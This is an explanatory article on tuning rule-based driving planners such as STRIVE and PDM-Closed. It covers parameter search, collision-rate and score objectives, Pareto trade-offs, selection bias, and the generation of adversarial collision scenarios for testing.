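# Tuning rule-based driving planners: ordinary driving against robustness in dangerous scenarios

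## What is a rule-based driving planner, and what is there to tune?

A rule-based driving planner is a program that chooses an automated vehicle's path and speed using hand-written rules and cost functions rather than a trained neural network. The rules contain parameters, which are numbers that a developer must choose, such as the highest speed the car may drive or the risk of collision it may accept. A setting is a choice of values for all the parameters. The same planner can drive very differently under different settings. For example, it might wait at a junction under one setting but pull into a gap in traffic under another.

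In most automated vehicles, the planner is one stage in a chain. Perception software turns camera and lidar data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and prediction software estimates where those objects will go. The planner then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time for reaching each point on it. A controller converts the trajectory into motion that the car can physically carry out. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes this chain as the usual design, though some newer systems train all the stages jointly. Papers differ on which stages they count as the planner. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that generates dangerous traffic situations for a given planner. The paper counts prediction, planning and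 control all as "the planner" and assumes perfect perception.

Five years ago, Rempe and colleagues wrote that rule-based planners were still the norm in practical vehicles, though industry practice may have changed since. The engineering reasons for using such planners hold up better. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) credits them with predictable, explainable behavior, whereas learned planners adapt better to varied traffic but produce output that is hard to verify. A developer can also change a setting in a rule-based planner in seconds, without retraining.

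### Driving in simulation

Developers compare settings by running the planner through simulated scenarios. A scenario is a short traffic situation, eight seconds long in STRIVE, with a map and the motion of the other road users. The vehicle the planner controls is called the ego vehicle, and one simulated run through a scenario is called a rollout.

Rollouts matter most in closed-loop tests, where the planner replans as it drives and its actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, and the evaluator measures how close the planner's proposed trajectory came to the human driver's. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative correlation between the results of the two tests, with the planners that best matched human trajectories tending to drive worse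 once they controlled the car.

In closed-loop simulation, the planner drives the ego vehicle, but something else has to move the other road users. The simplest method is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded motion and do not react to the ego vehicle. Their behavior is real, at least until the planner departs from what the human driver did. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human did not, the replayed car behind keeps coming. Rempe and colleagues attribute some of the collisions in their ordinary scenarios to this, and no planner setting can remove those collisions. Dauner and colleagues describe another artifact, in which objects can appear right in front of the ego vehicle when it gets ahead of the human's recorded position. Reactive simulation avoids some of these problems by giving the other vehicles a simple driving model, but the resulting traffic is rather passive and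 sticks to the middle of its lanes.

STRIVE uses the collision rate for tuning, which is the share of scenarios in a set in which the ego vehicle collides. A scrape counts as much as a high-speed crash, so Rempe and colleagues report the speed at impact separately. The rate also includes collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, whereas some benchmarks penalize only those that are, such as driving into a stationary object.

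Two datasets supply most of the traffic. nuScenes contains 20-second clips of driving in Boston and Singapore. Rempe and colleagues cut these clips into their eight-second scenarios. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and comes with a closed-loop simulator with both log replay and reactive traffic.

### The STRIVE planner

To try out their scenarios, Rempe and colleagues wrote a small planner of their own as a stand-in for a real one. They modeled it on the planners of successful teams in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. It relies on a lane graph, a map of lane centerlines and the connections between them, and it runs through the same cycle again and again:

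1. It extracts from the lane graph a finite set of smooth curves that each vehicle might follow.
2. It predicts how the other vehicles will move along their curves.
3. It generates candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle and uses the predictions to estimate, for each candidate $\tau$, a probability of collision $p_{\text{col}}(\tau)$.
4. It discards every candidate whose probability is not below a threshold $p_{\max}$ and takes, from the rest, the one that covers the most distance. If none is below the threshold, it takes the candidate with the lowest probability of collision.
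5. It repeats all this five times a second.

In each STRIVE rollout, the planner receives two seconds of traffic history and then drives for six seconds, making about thirty decisions. These decisions only set its speed, because it cannot change lanes and always follows the same path through the lane graph from a given starting point.

To illustrate step 4 with an invented example, suppose that a car is waiting at a side road and may pull out. The ego vehicle would travel 15 meters if it braked, 50 meters if it held its speed, and 60 meters if it accelerated, with collision probabilities of 0.01, 0.08, and 0.15 respectively. The planner chooses the action that covers the most distance without exceeding $p_{\max}$, so it brakes when $p_{\max}$ is 0.05, holds its speed at 0.1, and accelerates at 0.2. A higher $p_{\max}$ therefore lets the planner accept more collision risk to cover more distance.

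That holds only while some candidate is below the threshold. Once every candidate is too risky, the planner ignores distance and looks for the least dangerous one, and the exact value of $p_{\max}$ no longer affects the choice. In the worst moments of an emergency, the outcome depends on the other parameters, which determine which candidates exist and how the planner ranks them.

The maximum speed and the maximum forward acceleration determine which candidates exist. A higher speed limit adds trajectories that go farther, and the distance rule ranks those higher whenever the planner rates them safe enough. A higher acceleration limit lets the car reach its speed sooner and may let it clear a crossing before another vehicle arrives. Step 4 has no term for passenger comfort, so only these two limits and the risk threshold restrain the car on an empty road.

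Rempe and colleagues also tune the parameters used to calculate $p_{\text{col}}$, though they publish no formula for it. A value of $p_{\max}$ means little unless we know how $p_{\text{col}}$ is calculated. If a change in the calculation doubles every estimate, a planner with $p_{\max}$ at 0.2 behaves as it did before with 0.1. The search in STRIVE varies all of these parameters together, over 432 combinations.

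### PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model

The STRIVE planner has hardly any life outside its own paper. The rule-based planner that researchers most often use as a yardstick is PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built for nuPlan. At its core is a formula from traffic physics, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration of a car that follows another in the same lane:

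$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car in front, and $\Delta v$ is the rate at which the gap is closing. On an empty road, the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car accelerates at up to $a$ until it nears its target speed $v_0$. As the gap $s$ shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$, the last term grows and the car brakes. The desired gap has a fixed part $s_0$, a part that grows with speed, and a part that grows with the closing rate.

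Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list the values for a plain IDM planner and for PDM-Closed:

| Parameter | Meaning | Plain IDM planner | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | target speed | speed limit | 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of speed limit |
| $s_0$ | gap at standstill | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
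| $T$ | time gap to the car in front | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| $b$ | deceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how late acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 | 10 |

With the PDM-Closed values, the desired gap for a car at 10 m/s behind another at the same speed is 16 meters. If the car in front is standing still, the desired gap grows to almost 40 meters. If the actual gap to that standing car is 20 meters and the target speed is 15 m/s, the car brakes at about 4.4 m/s². This exceeds $b$, which the supplement labels a maximum, although the formula doesn't enforce it. Treiber and colleagues call $b$ the "comfortable" deceleration and show that the excess is deliberate. When a fast approach to an obstacle requires braking at twice $b$ to avoid a crash, the model brakes at roughly four times $b$ to get the situation back under control. They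 describe the model as collision-free, but only for cars following one another in a single lane, with nobody cutting in from the side.

Changing a single parameter can greatly affect a planner's performance. Dauner and colleagues cut $a$ from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² in the plain IDM planner, and its closed-loop score on nuPlan, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 77 to 54 in reactive traffic and from 76 to 66 under log replay. Its open-loop score, which measures resemblance to human trajectories, rose from 38 to 48, so a developer tuning for that score would have chosen the setting that performed worse in closed loop.

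The target speed was harder to tune. No single value of $v_0$ worked across scenarios, because the car either drove aggressively or made too little progress. PDM-Closed avoids the choice by trying several values every time it plans. It finds a lane centerline along the route and assumes that all other road users keep their current velocity. It then computes 15 four-second proposals, one for each pairing of five target speeds with three lateral positions (on the centerline, or one meter to either side). The planner simulates how the car would move if it tried to follow each proposal, and scores the results.

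The score is the product of two factors. The first penalizes at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic, and a collision with a moving road user sets it to zero. The second is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). The planner follows the highest-scoring proposal unless it leads to a collision within two seconds, in which case the planner overrides this choice and brakes. Le Large and colleagues add that the override works only below 5 m/s and brakes at 4.05 m/s², which is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking and mild for a last resort.

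Removing the range of target speeds lowered PDM-Closed's result in reactive traffic by four points, from 92 to 88, and removing the lateral offsets lowered it by three. Trying several values of a parameter and using the score to choose among them therefore helps, at least for target speed. The other IDM values and the weights in the score are still fixed numbers that someone chose. PDM-Closed also keeps to its lane, much like the STRIVE planner.

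### How hand-written planners compare today

When Dauner and colleagues published PDM-Closed, it scored 93 under log replay and 92 in reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The best learned planner in their comparison scored 73 and 72. Learned planners have since closed most of that gap, but few are clearly ahead. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which generates trajectories with a diffusion model, averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. The highest Val14 scores listed by Le Large and colleagues are 95.6 and 94.2, for their own planner, Mosaic. At every step, Mosaic takes proposals from PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner, rejects those that would lead to a collision, and follows the best of the rest.

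These figures somewhat overstate how well PDM-Closed drives, because it picks its trajectories with nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade them. The reactive traffic also runs on IDM, which Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this with a different simulation of reactive traffic, and rule-based planners scored lower.

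Evidence from outside nuPlan is more mixed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen textbook planners in UniAD, a system that learns every step from camera image to trajectory, replacing only its learned planner. On a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark, nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The gains were largest with stationary and oncoming cars, but there was no gain against cars that steered at the ego vehicle.

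PDM-Closed also has trouble with difficult traffic, scoring 65.1 under log replay and 75.2 in reactive traffic on Test14-hard, a set of harder nuPlan scenarios. Look notes that these scenarios were chosen because PDM-Closed does badly on them, which accounts for some of the drop. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly objects that results on benchmarks of rare situations in general partly reflect the fixed layout of paths that PDM-Closed considers. A low score on such a set can mean that its settings are poor, or that no setting would have helped because the planner never considers the necessary maneuver.

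### One setting for all traffic

The STRIVE planner uses the same parameter values when it follows a bus as when a truck swerves into its path. A high acceleration limit might help it avoid the truck, but because the planner always takes the longest acceptable trajectory, the same limit makes it surge into every opening when it follows the bus. A strict risk threshold makes the planner brake for every remote possibility of a collision, so it makes little progress in dense traffic. PDM-Closed avoids this trade-off for its target speed, but not for its acceleration, time gap or scoring weights.

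A developer who has to choose one set of values will naturally compare the options by how well the car drives in recorded traffic. Near-collisions are rare in those recordings, so the values that score best may have barely been tested in emergencies.

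## How are settings searched and selected?

To tune a planner, a developer needs a way to propose settings and a rule for choosing among them. Rempe and colleagues use about the simplest version of each. They try every combination on a fixed list and keep the one with the lowest collision rate:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\theta, s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is a setting, $\Theta$ is the list of settings to try, and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the scenarios. The function $c$ is 1 if the ego vehicle collides in the rollout and 0 otherwise, so the average is the collision rate. Because the average covers only these $N$ scenarios, the same search on different scenarios could select a different setting.

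### The grid search in STRIVE

In a grid search, the developer picks a few values for each parameter and tries every combination. Rempe and colleagues started from default values that they had set by hand after watching rollouts in a small part of nuScenes. They then searched these ranges:

| Parameter | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold $p_{\max}$ | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Maximum speed | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
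| Maximum forward acceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Parameters for calculating $p_{\text{col}}$ | not published | not published |

The grid has 432 settings. The first search used 800 regular scenarios, which are taken unaltered from recordings of ordinary driving. Running every setting through every scenario takes 345,600 rollouts of eight seconds each, or 768 hours of simulated driving, in which the planner makes about ten million decisions.

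This search is feasible because the simulator only moves vehicles around a map and doesn't render camera images. But the number of rollouts rises steeply with the number of parameters. Adding one parameter with four values would bring the search to almost 1.4 million rollouts.

With 800 scenarios, each collision changes the collision rate by 0.125 percentage points. Only a fairly small number of rates are plausible for the 432 settings, so ties are likely. Rempe and colleagues break ties by choosing the setting with the lowest acceleration, which usually means a smoother ride. Comfort has no other influence, so a setting with one fewer collision ranks above another however roughly it drives.

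*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) reports a similar grid search for a PDM planner, using generated collision scenarios, and breaks the results down by scenario type. The tuned setting lowered the collision rate from 27.8% to 20.8% in left turns across oncoming traffic, but only from 72.6% to 70.4% in rear-end situations. In lane changes, the rate rose from 8.1% to 8.7%. The setting with the lowest average collision rate therefore depends on how many scenarios of each type the developer includes.

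### Searching with fewer rollouts

Random search draws each parameter's value at random from its range. Every draw tests a new value of every parameter, while a grid search repeats the same few values. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one setting from the best 1% of the search space, no matter how many parameters there are, though even the best 1% may not be good enough. The method is still used, for example in Look, which tuned the cost weights and clearance margins of sixteen textbook planners.

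Grid search and random search both ignore the results so far. Bayesian optimization uses them to decide what to try next, which helps when each trial is slow. Ortolani, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation*, tuned eleven parameters of a four-legged robot's controller with a variant called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. Even two values per parameter would have made a grid of 2,048 settings. Their search tested 120:

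1. It tests 20 random settings.
2. It divides all the settings tested so far into the best 15% and the rest.
3. It estimates two probability densities over the parameter ranges, $\ell(\theta)$ from the good settings and $g(\theta)$ from the rest.
4. It draws 20 candidates from $\ell$ and tests the one with the highest ratio $\ell(\theta)/g(\theta)$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has tested 120 settings, and keeps the best.

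The ratio in step 4 is high where good settings are common and bad ones are rare. Ortolani and colleagues rate each setting by a weighted sum of its scores in different navigation scenarios, which lets developers give some scenarios more weight. With the settings found by the search, their walking robot reached its goal in 18 of 20 runs across three simulated environments, one of which the search had not used, compared with 13 of 20 with hand-tuned settings. In a real room, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 with hand-tuned settings. These samples are small, and walking among furniture is very different from driving in traffic.

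*A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024) applied Bayesian optimization to a car controller that follows a given trajectory. The search minimized deviation from the reference path and speed, neither of which involves other road users. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well Bayesian optimization would tune a planner that has to decide when to pull out.

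A third approach is to calculate how the result changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters to improve it. This does not work directly with collisions, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves the number of collisions unchanged. *HPTune* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two quantities that vary smoothly, the predicted distance to each obstacle and the speed at which the gap is closing. It evaluates both along the whole planned trajectory, including the part the car will never drive because it replans first, so a near miss in a plan is enough to change the parameters.

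Zuo and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, where a car had to cross a 40-meter square among other vehicles moving at random. The improvement leveled off after about 200 updates. Their method raised the pass rate by 13.7% with four obstacles and by 8.3% with six, compared with an earlier method that evaluates only the motion the car has carried out. The test used a real collision-avoidance planner, but the open square lacked the lanes, junctions and rights of way of road traffic.

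### Fitting settings to a human driver

A developer can also tune a planner to imitate a good driver, without having to define good driving. Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024), in *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, used this approach at BMW for a planner that steers a car along its lane. They recorded a human driver on a test track, entering a right-hand curve at about 90 km/h and then a tight left-hand curve at about 60 km/h. They then simulated the planner on the same stretch and adjusted five cost weights to minimize the squared differences between the simulated and human drives in lateral position, heading and curvature.

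All three optimization methods improved considerably on the hand-tuned weights. They started from the same weights but ended at different ones, because each method only searches for improvements near its current weights. In a tight curve, the human driver strayed up to 45 centimeters from the lane center, while the tuned planner stayed much closer to it. No choice of the five weights could fully reproduce the driver's behavior, because the planner's cost function always penalizes leaving the center.

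The test involved lane following without other traffic. The approach is difficult to apply to emergencies because it needs recordings of people driving well in situations that rarely occur and that nobody wants to stage.

Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, need the expert to say only which way a plan should change, such as "slower" or "further left". Their method calculates how each term in the cost function would change the plan on its own. The developer can then raise the weights of terms that move the plan in the desired direction and lower the weights of those that move it the opposite way. For linear systems, they prove that raising the weight of a helpful term makes some plan in the desired direction score better than the old one. They do not prove that the new best plan lies in that direction, though they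 found that it did in practice.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to turn a passenger's request into whole-number weights for the planner's cost terms. The planner also heavily penalizes trajectories with a collision probability above 0.05, and the language model cannot change that penalty. In STRIVE, by contrast, 0.05 is the strictest value of $p_{\max}$ on the grid, and the search can select a threshold four times as high.

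### What the collision rate leaves out

The collision rate is a clear and uncontroversial goal, but it leaves out most of what happens in a rollout. A car that misses a truck by ten centimeters scores the same as one that never comes near it. The rate also leaves out severity, so a setting can reduce the number of collisions while making the remaining ones worse. It does include the rear-end collisions that log replay produces, so tuning on log-replay scenarios may produce a planner that brakes too little.

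Collision rate also leaves out progress, and this omission could do the most damage. A car that never moves has very few collisions. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes similar behavior in PDM-Closed, which brakes and stays where it is if none of its proposals is free of infractions. By collision rate alone, that is a success, even if the only obstacle is a parked car that it could have driven around.

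Look found something similar in four of the textbook planners, which choose only the speed along a fixed path. With their tuned weights, they barely accelerated from the starting speed on the photorealistic benchmark and completed little of the route. Look had tuned them to avoid collisions and stay close to a human trajectory, with no separate term for progress. The missing term may explain the slow driving, but so may the fact that Look tuned the planners on a different benchmark.

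The STRIVE planner largely avoids this problem because it has a fixed rule to choose the candidate that covers the most distance, and because the grid limits how timid its settings can be. Even the most timid setting lets the car accelerate at 3.0 m/s² up to 45 km/h, so the car drives off on a clear road under all 432 settings. This protection is weaker in dense traffic, where a strict threshold can rule out every candidate. The distance rule then no longer applies, and the least risky choice may well be to stop. If a planner had a tunable weight on progress instead of a fixed rule, the same search could reduce that weight to almost zero.

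Ortolani and colleagues account for progress in the score. Under their formula, a robot that barely moves can get up to 0.35 points for smoothness, clearance and a direct path. A robot that reaches its goal gets 0.35 points for arriving, plus more for how well it got there.

### Combining several goals

nuPlan's driving score, which has nearly the same form as the internal score of PDM-Closed, is a more elaborate attempt to put everything into one number. *CaRL* (2025) gives the weights in its averaged part as 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. With these weights, failing the comfort test costs as much as losing 40% of the progress score. Somebody had to decide on that exchange rate, and a developer who tunes against the score adopts it, perhaps without noticing.

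*CaRL* also warns that a reward with such trade-offs creates local minima, where every small change makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. These can trap methods that improve a setting step by step, but not a grid search, which tries every setting on its list.

The alternative is to keep the goals separate. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is better on one goal without being worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of all such settings. In this invented example, a developer has measured four settings on the same scenarios:

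| Setting | Collision rate | Average distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60 m |
| B | 4% | 75 m |
| C | 6% | 100 m |
| D | 5% | 70 m |

The planner collides less and gets farther with B than with D, so there is no reason to choose D. A, B and C form the Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on how much collision risk the developer will accept for more progress. A developer who compared only collision rates would select A without seeing this trade-off.

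A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises, such as B. Suppose the developer subtracts $\lambda$ meters from the distance for each percentage point of collisions. B then scores higher than A only if $\lambda$ is below 7.5, and higher than C only if $\lambda$ is above 12.5. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) states that, in general, a weighted sum finds only the points of the front that lie on its convex hull, which is the outer boundary with any dents filled in.

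Someone still has to choose a point on the Pareto front, and some points are useless in practice. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Path-following MPC for Vehicle Guidance* (2021) used Bayesian optimization to find the front for a path-following controller. At one point on the front, the car tracked its path very accurately and comfortably but drove very slowly. An expert's hand-set values were almost Pareto-optimal, so the search mainly showed what alternatives were available.

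*Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied the idea to recordings of automated vehicles, scoring each moment for safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal. A moment on an empty road can score higher than one at a busy junction whatever the settings, so this result does not show that the vehicles' settings were poor the rest of the time. A developer has to run all the settings through the same scenarios to find the Pareto front for a planner.

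### What happens when planners are optimized for a score

A more complete score may still miss something, and optimizing for it can make the omission matter. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners before and after they were optimized for driving scores. The planners were learned, but the main score weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 5:5:2, as PDM-Closed does internally.

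This score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly equal in everything the score measures, but one trajectory in each pair traveled against the direction of its lane, by 8.8 meters on average. The mean difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comfort term also rarely affected the score, since only 0.14% of evaluations failed it. A smooth ride and a much rougher one receive the same comfort score if both stay within the limits.

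Some optimized planners got worse in these respects. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one version of the planner ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but its planned heading became more than three times as jittery and its compliance with the driving direction fell slightly. On nuPlan, a planner called Plan-R1 scored higher after training, but its sharpest changes in acceleration became sharper. However, NoRD, which started from a much lower score, also improved on most of the other measures.

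How the simulator turned plans into motion mattered even more. Zhu and colleagues ran the same planners in closed loop, once with a controller that steered a simulated vehicle along the plan and once with the car placed exactly where the plan put it. Optimization raised ReCogDrive's score by 0.218 with the controller but lowered it by 0.236 without it. Three of the five planners tested showed this reversal, and the other two improved either way.

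These effects may well be smaller when a developer tunes a rule-based planner, because its handful of parameters gives it far less freedom than a neural network to develop strange behavior. However, the score still has the same gaps, and the collision rate has more gaps than the score. The result about controllers is also relevant to STRIVE, where the planner's output directly becomes the ego vehicle's next position. The ranking of the 432 settings could change once a real controller has to make a real car follow the plan.

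### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even with a perfect objective, picking the best of many settings on a limited set of scenarios produces an overly optimistic estimate of that setting's performance. Each measured collision rate depends partly on chance, and the lowest one is likely to be below its setting's true rate.

Suppose all 432 settings had the same true collision rate of 5%. On 800 scenarios, each would collide 40 times on average, with a standard deviation of about six. If the results were independent, the lowest count among the 432 would be only about 23. The developer would report a collision rate of 2.9% for that setting and consider it clearly the best, although all the settings were equally good.

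The real bias in STRIVE is probably much smaller. All the settings are tested on the same scenarios, and similar settings tend to collide in the same ones, so chance affects their results in largely the same way. On the other hand, some of the 800 scenarios overlap, so they contain less information than 800 independent ones would.

The standard remedy is to test the winning setting again on scenarios not used in the search. Rempe and colleagues do this with the nuScenes test set. Their regular-tuned planner, which uses the setting that won on the 800 regular scenarios, collided in 4.6% of the regular test scenarios. Retesting removes the selection bias from the reported collision rate, but it does not show that the search picked the right setting.

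A developer can judge the choice between two settings by comparing them scenario by scenario. For example, one setting might collide in 36 of 800 scenarios and the other in 40. If their outcomes differ in only eight scenarios, with the first colliding in two and the second in the other six, the evidence for the first is weak. Eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. The other 792 scenarios don't help to choose between the settings, because either both collide or neither does.

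## How are challenging scenarios generated, and which are fit for tuning?

Recorded driving contains few scenarios that separate good planner settings from bad ones. Rempe and colleagues picked 496 of 1,200 recorded nuScenes scenarios because another vehicle could plausibly have hit the ego vehicle. Their planner, using its hand-set default values, collided in only 1.2% of the 496, or about six. The other 490 or so are of little use for ranking settings, since many settings would probably get through them safely.

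Real crashes are hard to use instead. nuScenes contains none. Collections of crash videos exist, but *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* says their coverage is biased and that they don't label the type of collision or the time leading up to it. A planner also can't drive in a video. Seeking out dangerous situations on public roads would be expensive and, as *AGENTS-LLM* points out, ethically doubtful.

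Developers make dangerous scenarios in simulation, often by altering recorded scenes. STRIVE, for example, changes how the other vehicles in a recorded scene move until the planner collides with one of them.

### A model of ordinary traffic

It would be easy to steer some vehicle into the ego vehicle, but the result would not look like traffic. STRIVE instead moves the vehicles indirectly, through a neural network that has learned from nuScenes how cars and trucks drive. The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and to rebuild the example from it. This one compresses the next six seconds of each vehicle's motion into 32 numbers. It is "conditional" because it also receives the map and the past two seconds of everyone's motion. It has three parts:

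- The encoder turns a known future, such as a recorded one, into latent vectors.
- The prior looks only at the past and the map, and gives a probability distribution over latent vectors for each vehicle. It therefore measures how likely a given future is.
- The decoder turns latent vectors back into trajectories, half a second at a time. At each step it takes account of where the other vehicles are, so that one can respond to another.

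The decoder outputs accelerations rather than positions, and a simple physical model of a steered vehicle (the kinematic bicycle model) converts them into motion. This keeps the motion physically possible even when the latent vector is unusual, but it makes predictions slightly less accurate. On the nuScenes prediction test, the best of ten predicted trajectories was off by 1.75 meters on average, compared with 1.60 meters for a version without the bicycle model. In the traffic model's sampled futures, 5.6% of vehicles overlapped with another vehicle.

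### From a recorded scene to a collision

STRIVE searches for a collision by gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each latent vector would affect the distance between vehicles, then makes the changes that reduce it. This requires a planner whose output can be differentiated, which rules out most practical planners. Rempe and colleagues therefore treat the planner as a black box that they can run but not inspect, and use the traffic model to approximate it. The ego vehicle gets its own latent vector in that model, and STRIVE keeps adjusting the vector so that the decoded trajectory matches the real planner's.

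The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The encoder converts the recorded scene into latent vectors, and a short optimization refines them until the decoder reproduces the scene closely.
2. The decoder turns the current latent vectors into trajectories for all vehicles.
3. The real planner drives through the resulting traffic.
4. STRIVE adjusts the stand-in's latent vector to bring it closer to the planner's actual drive.
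5. STRIVE adjusts the other vehicles' latent vectors to bring one of them closer to the stand-in.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for 200 iterations.

A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes to generate. At the end, the stand-in was on average 1.23 meters from the rule-based planner's true position. The ego vehicle is about four meters long, so the stand-in is accurate enough to use as a target.

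Step 5 minimizes an adversarial loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta_t^i \,\lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2, \qquad \delta_t^i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t \rVert)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s} \exp(-\lVert y_s^j - \hat{y}_s \rVert)}$$

Here $y_t^i$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is that of the stand-in. The loss is a weighted sum of squared distances. The weights $\delta_t^i$ are a "softmin", so they add up to 1 and nearly all the weight goes to the vehicle and moment already closest to a collision.

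If there were only one moment, and three vehicles were 2, 4 and 10 meters from the stand-in, their weights would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. STRIVE would mostly pull the nearest vehicle closer, pull the second slightly and barely affect the third. Nobody has to choose the adversary beforehand, and it can change during the search if another vehicle gets closer.

### Keeping the traffic plausible

With only the adversarial loss, the vehicles would do anything to reach the ego vehicle. STRIVE adds three terms to restrain them:

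$$\min_{Z} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{init}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$$

$Z$ stands for the latent vectors of all vehicles except the ego vehicle. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ penalizes latent vectors that are unlikely under the prior. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$ penalizes moving far from the latent vectors of the recorded scene, which was realistic. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$ penalizes leaving the road and collisions among the other vehicles.

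The traffic model was trained on data without collisions, so its prior assigns low probability to almost any motion that leads to one. Rempe and colleagues found it hard to produce collisions with a strong prior term. They therefore weaken the prior and initialization terms for the likely adversary, which lets it behave strangely while the other vehicles drive normally. Each vehicle gets a factor $\gamma^i = 1 - \sum_t \delta_t^i$, which is near 0 for a vehicle that holds most of the softmin weight and near 1 for a bystander. The weight of the prior term increases with $\gamma^i$ from 0.005 to 1, and that of the initialization term from 0.05 to 0.5. In the example above, the prior term's weight is about eight times smaller for the nearest vehicle than for the farthest.

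Rempe and colleagues tested these choices by removing parts of the objective and attacking the rule-based planner again. In this table, a collision counts as solvable if a later search found a trajectory for the ego vehicle that avoids it.

| Version of the objective | Scenes with a collision | Share of those solvable | Adversary's acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.4% | 86.8% | 1.30 m/s² |
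| Without prior term | 27.2% | 83.9% | 1.29 m/s² |
| Without collision term | 38.0% | 82.1% | 1.42 m/s² |
| Without initialization term | 34.6% | 80.1% | 1.40 m/s² |
| Without initialization term or relaxation | 30.5% | 76.1% | 1.34 m/s² |
| Without initialization term, relaxation or softmin | 45.9% | 58.1% | 2.01 m/s² |

Each row covers a different set of collisions, so small differences between rows mean little. Removing the softmin has a clear effect because every vehicle then closes in on the ego vehicle at once, which produces many more collisions but leaves far fewer ways to avoid them. Removing the prior term changes surprisingly little, given that the learned prior is the paper's central idea. The adversary does leave the road more often without it (19.1% of the time instead of 13.3%). The decoder and the initialization term seem to account for much of the traffic's realism.

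The fifth row, which omits the relaxation, is also relevant to tuning. The adversary must drive about as typically as the other vehicles, yet collisions still occur in 30.5% of scenes. Rempe and colleagues suggest this version for generating collisions that arise from more usual traffic.

### What the attacks produced

The full attack raised the rule-based planner's collision rate on the 496 scenes from 1.2% to 27.4%, and 86.8% of the collisions were solvable. It thus produced about 136 collisions, about 118 of them solvable, from 1,200 recorded clips. The average relative speed at impact was also higher, at 9.65 m/s compared with 8.48 m/s in the unaltered scenes.

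Rempe and colleagues sorted the collisions into ten groups by where the adversary was and which way it faced at impact. Head-on collisions were the most common. The researchers attribute this partly to the planner's inability to change lanes. The generator therefore exposed a real weakness, but adjusting the acceleration limit or risk threshold cannot fix it.

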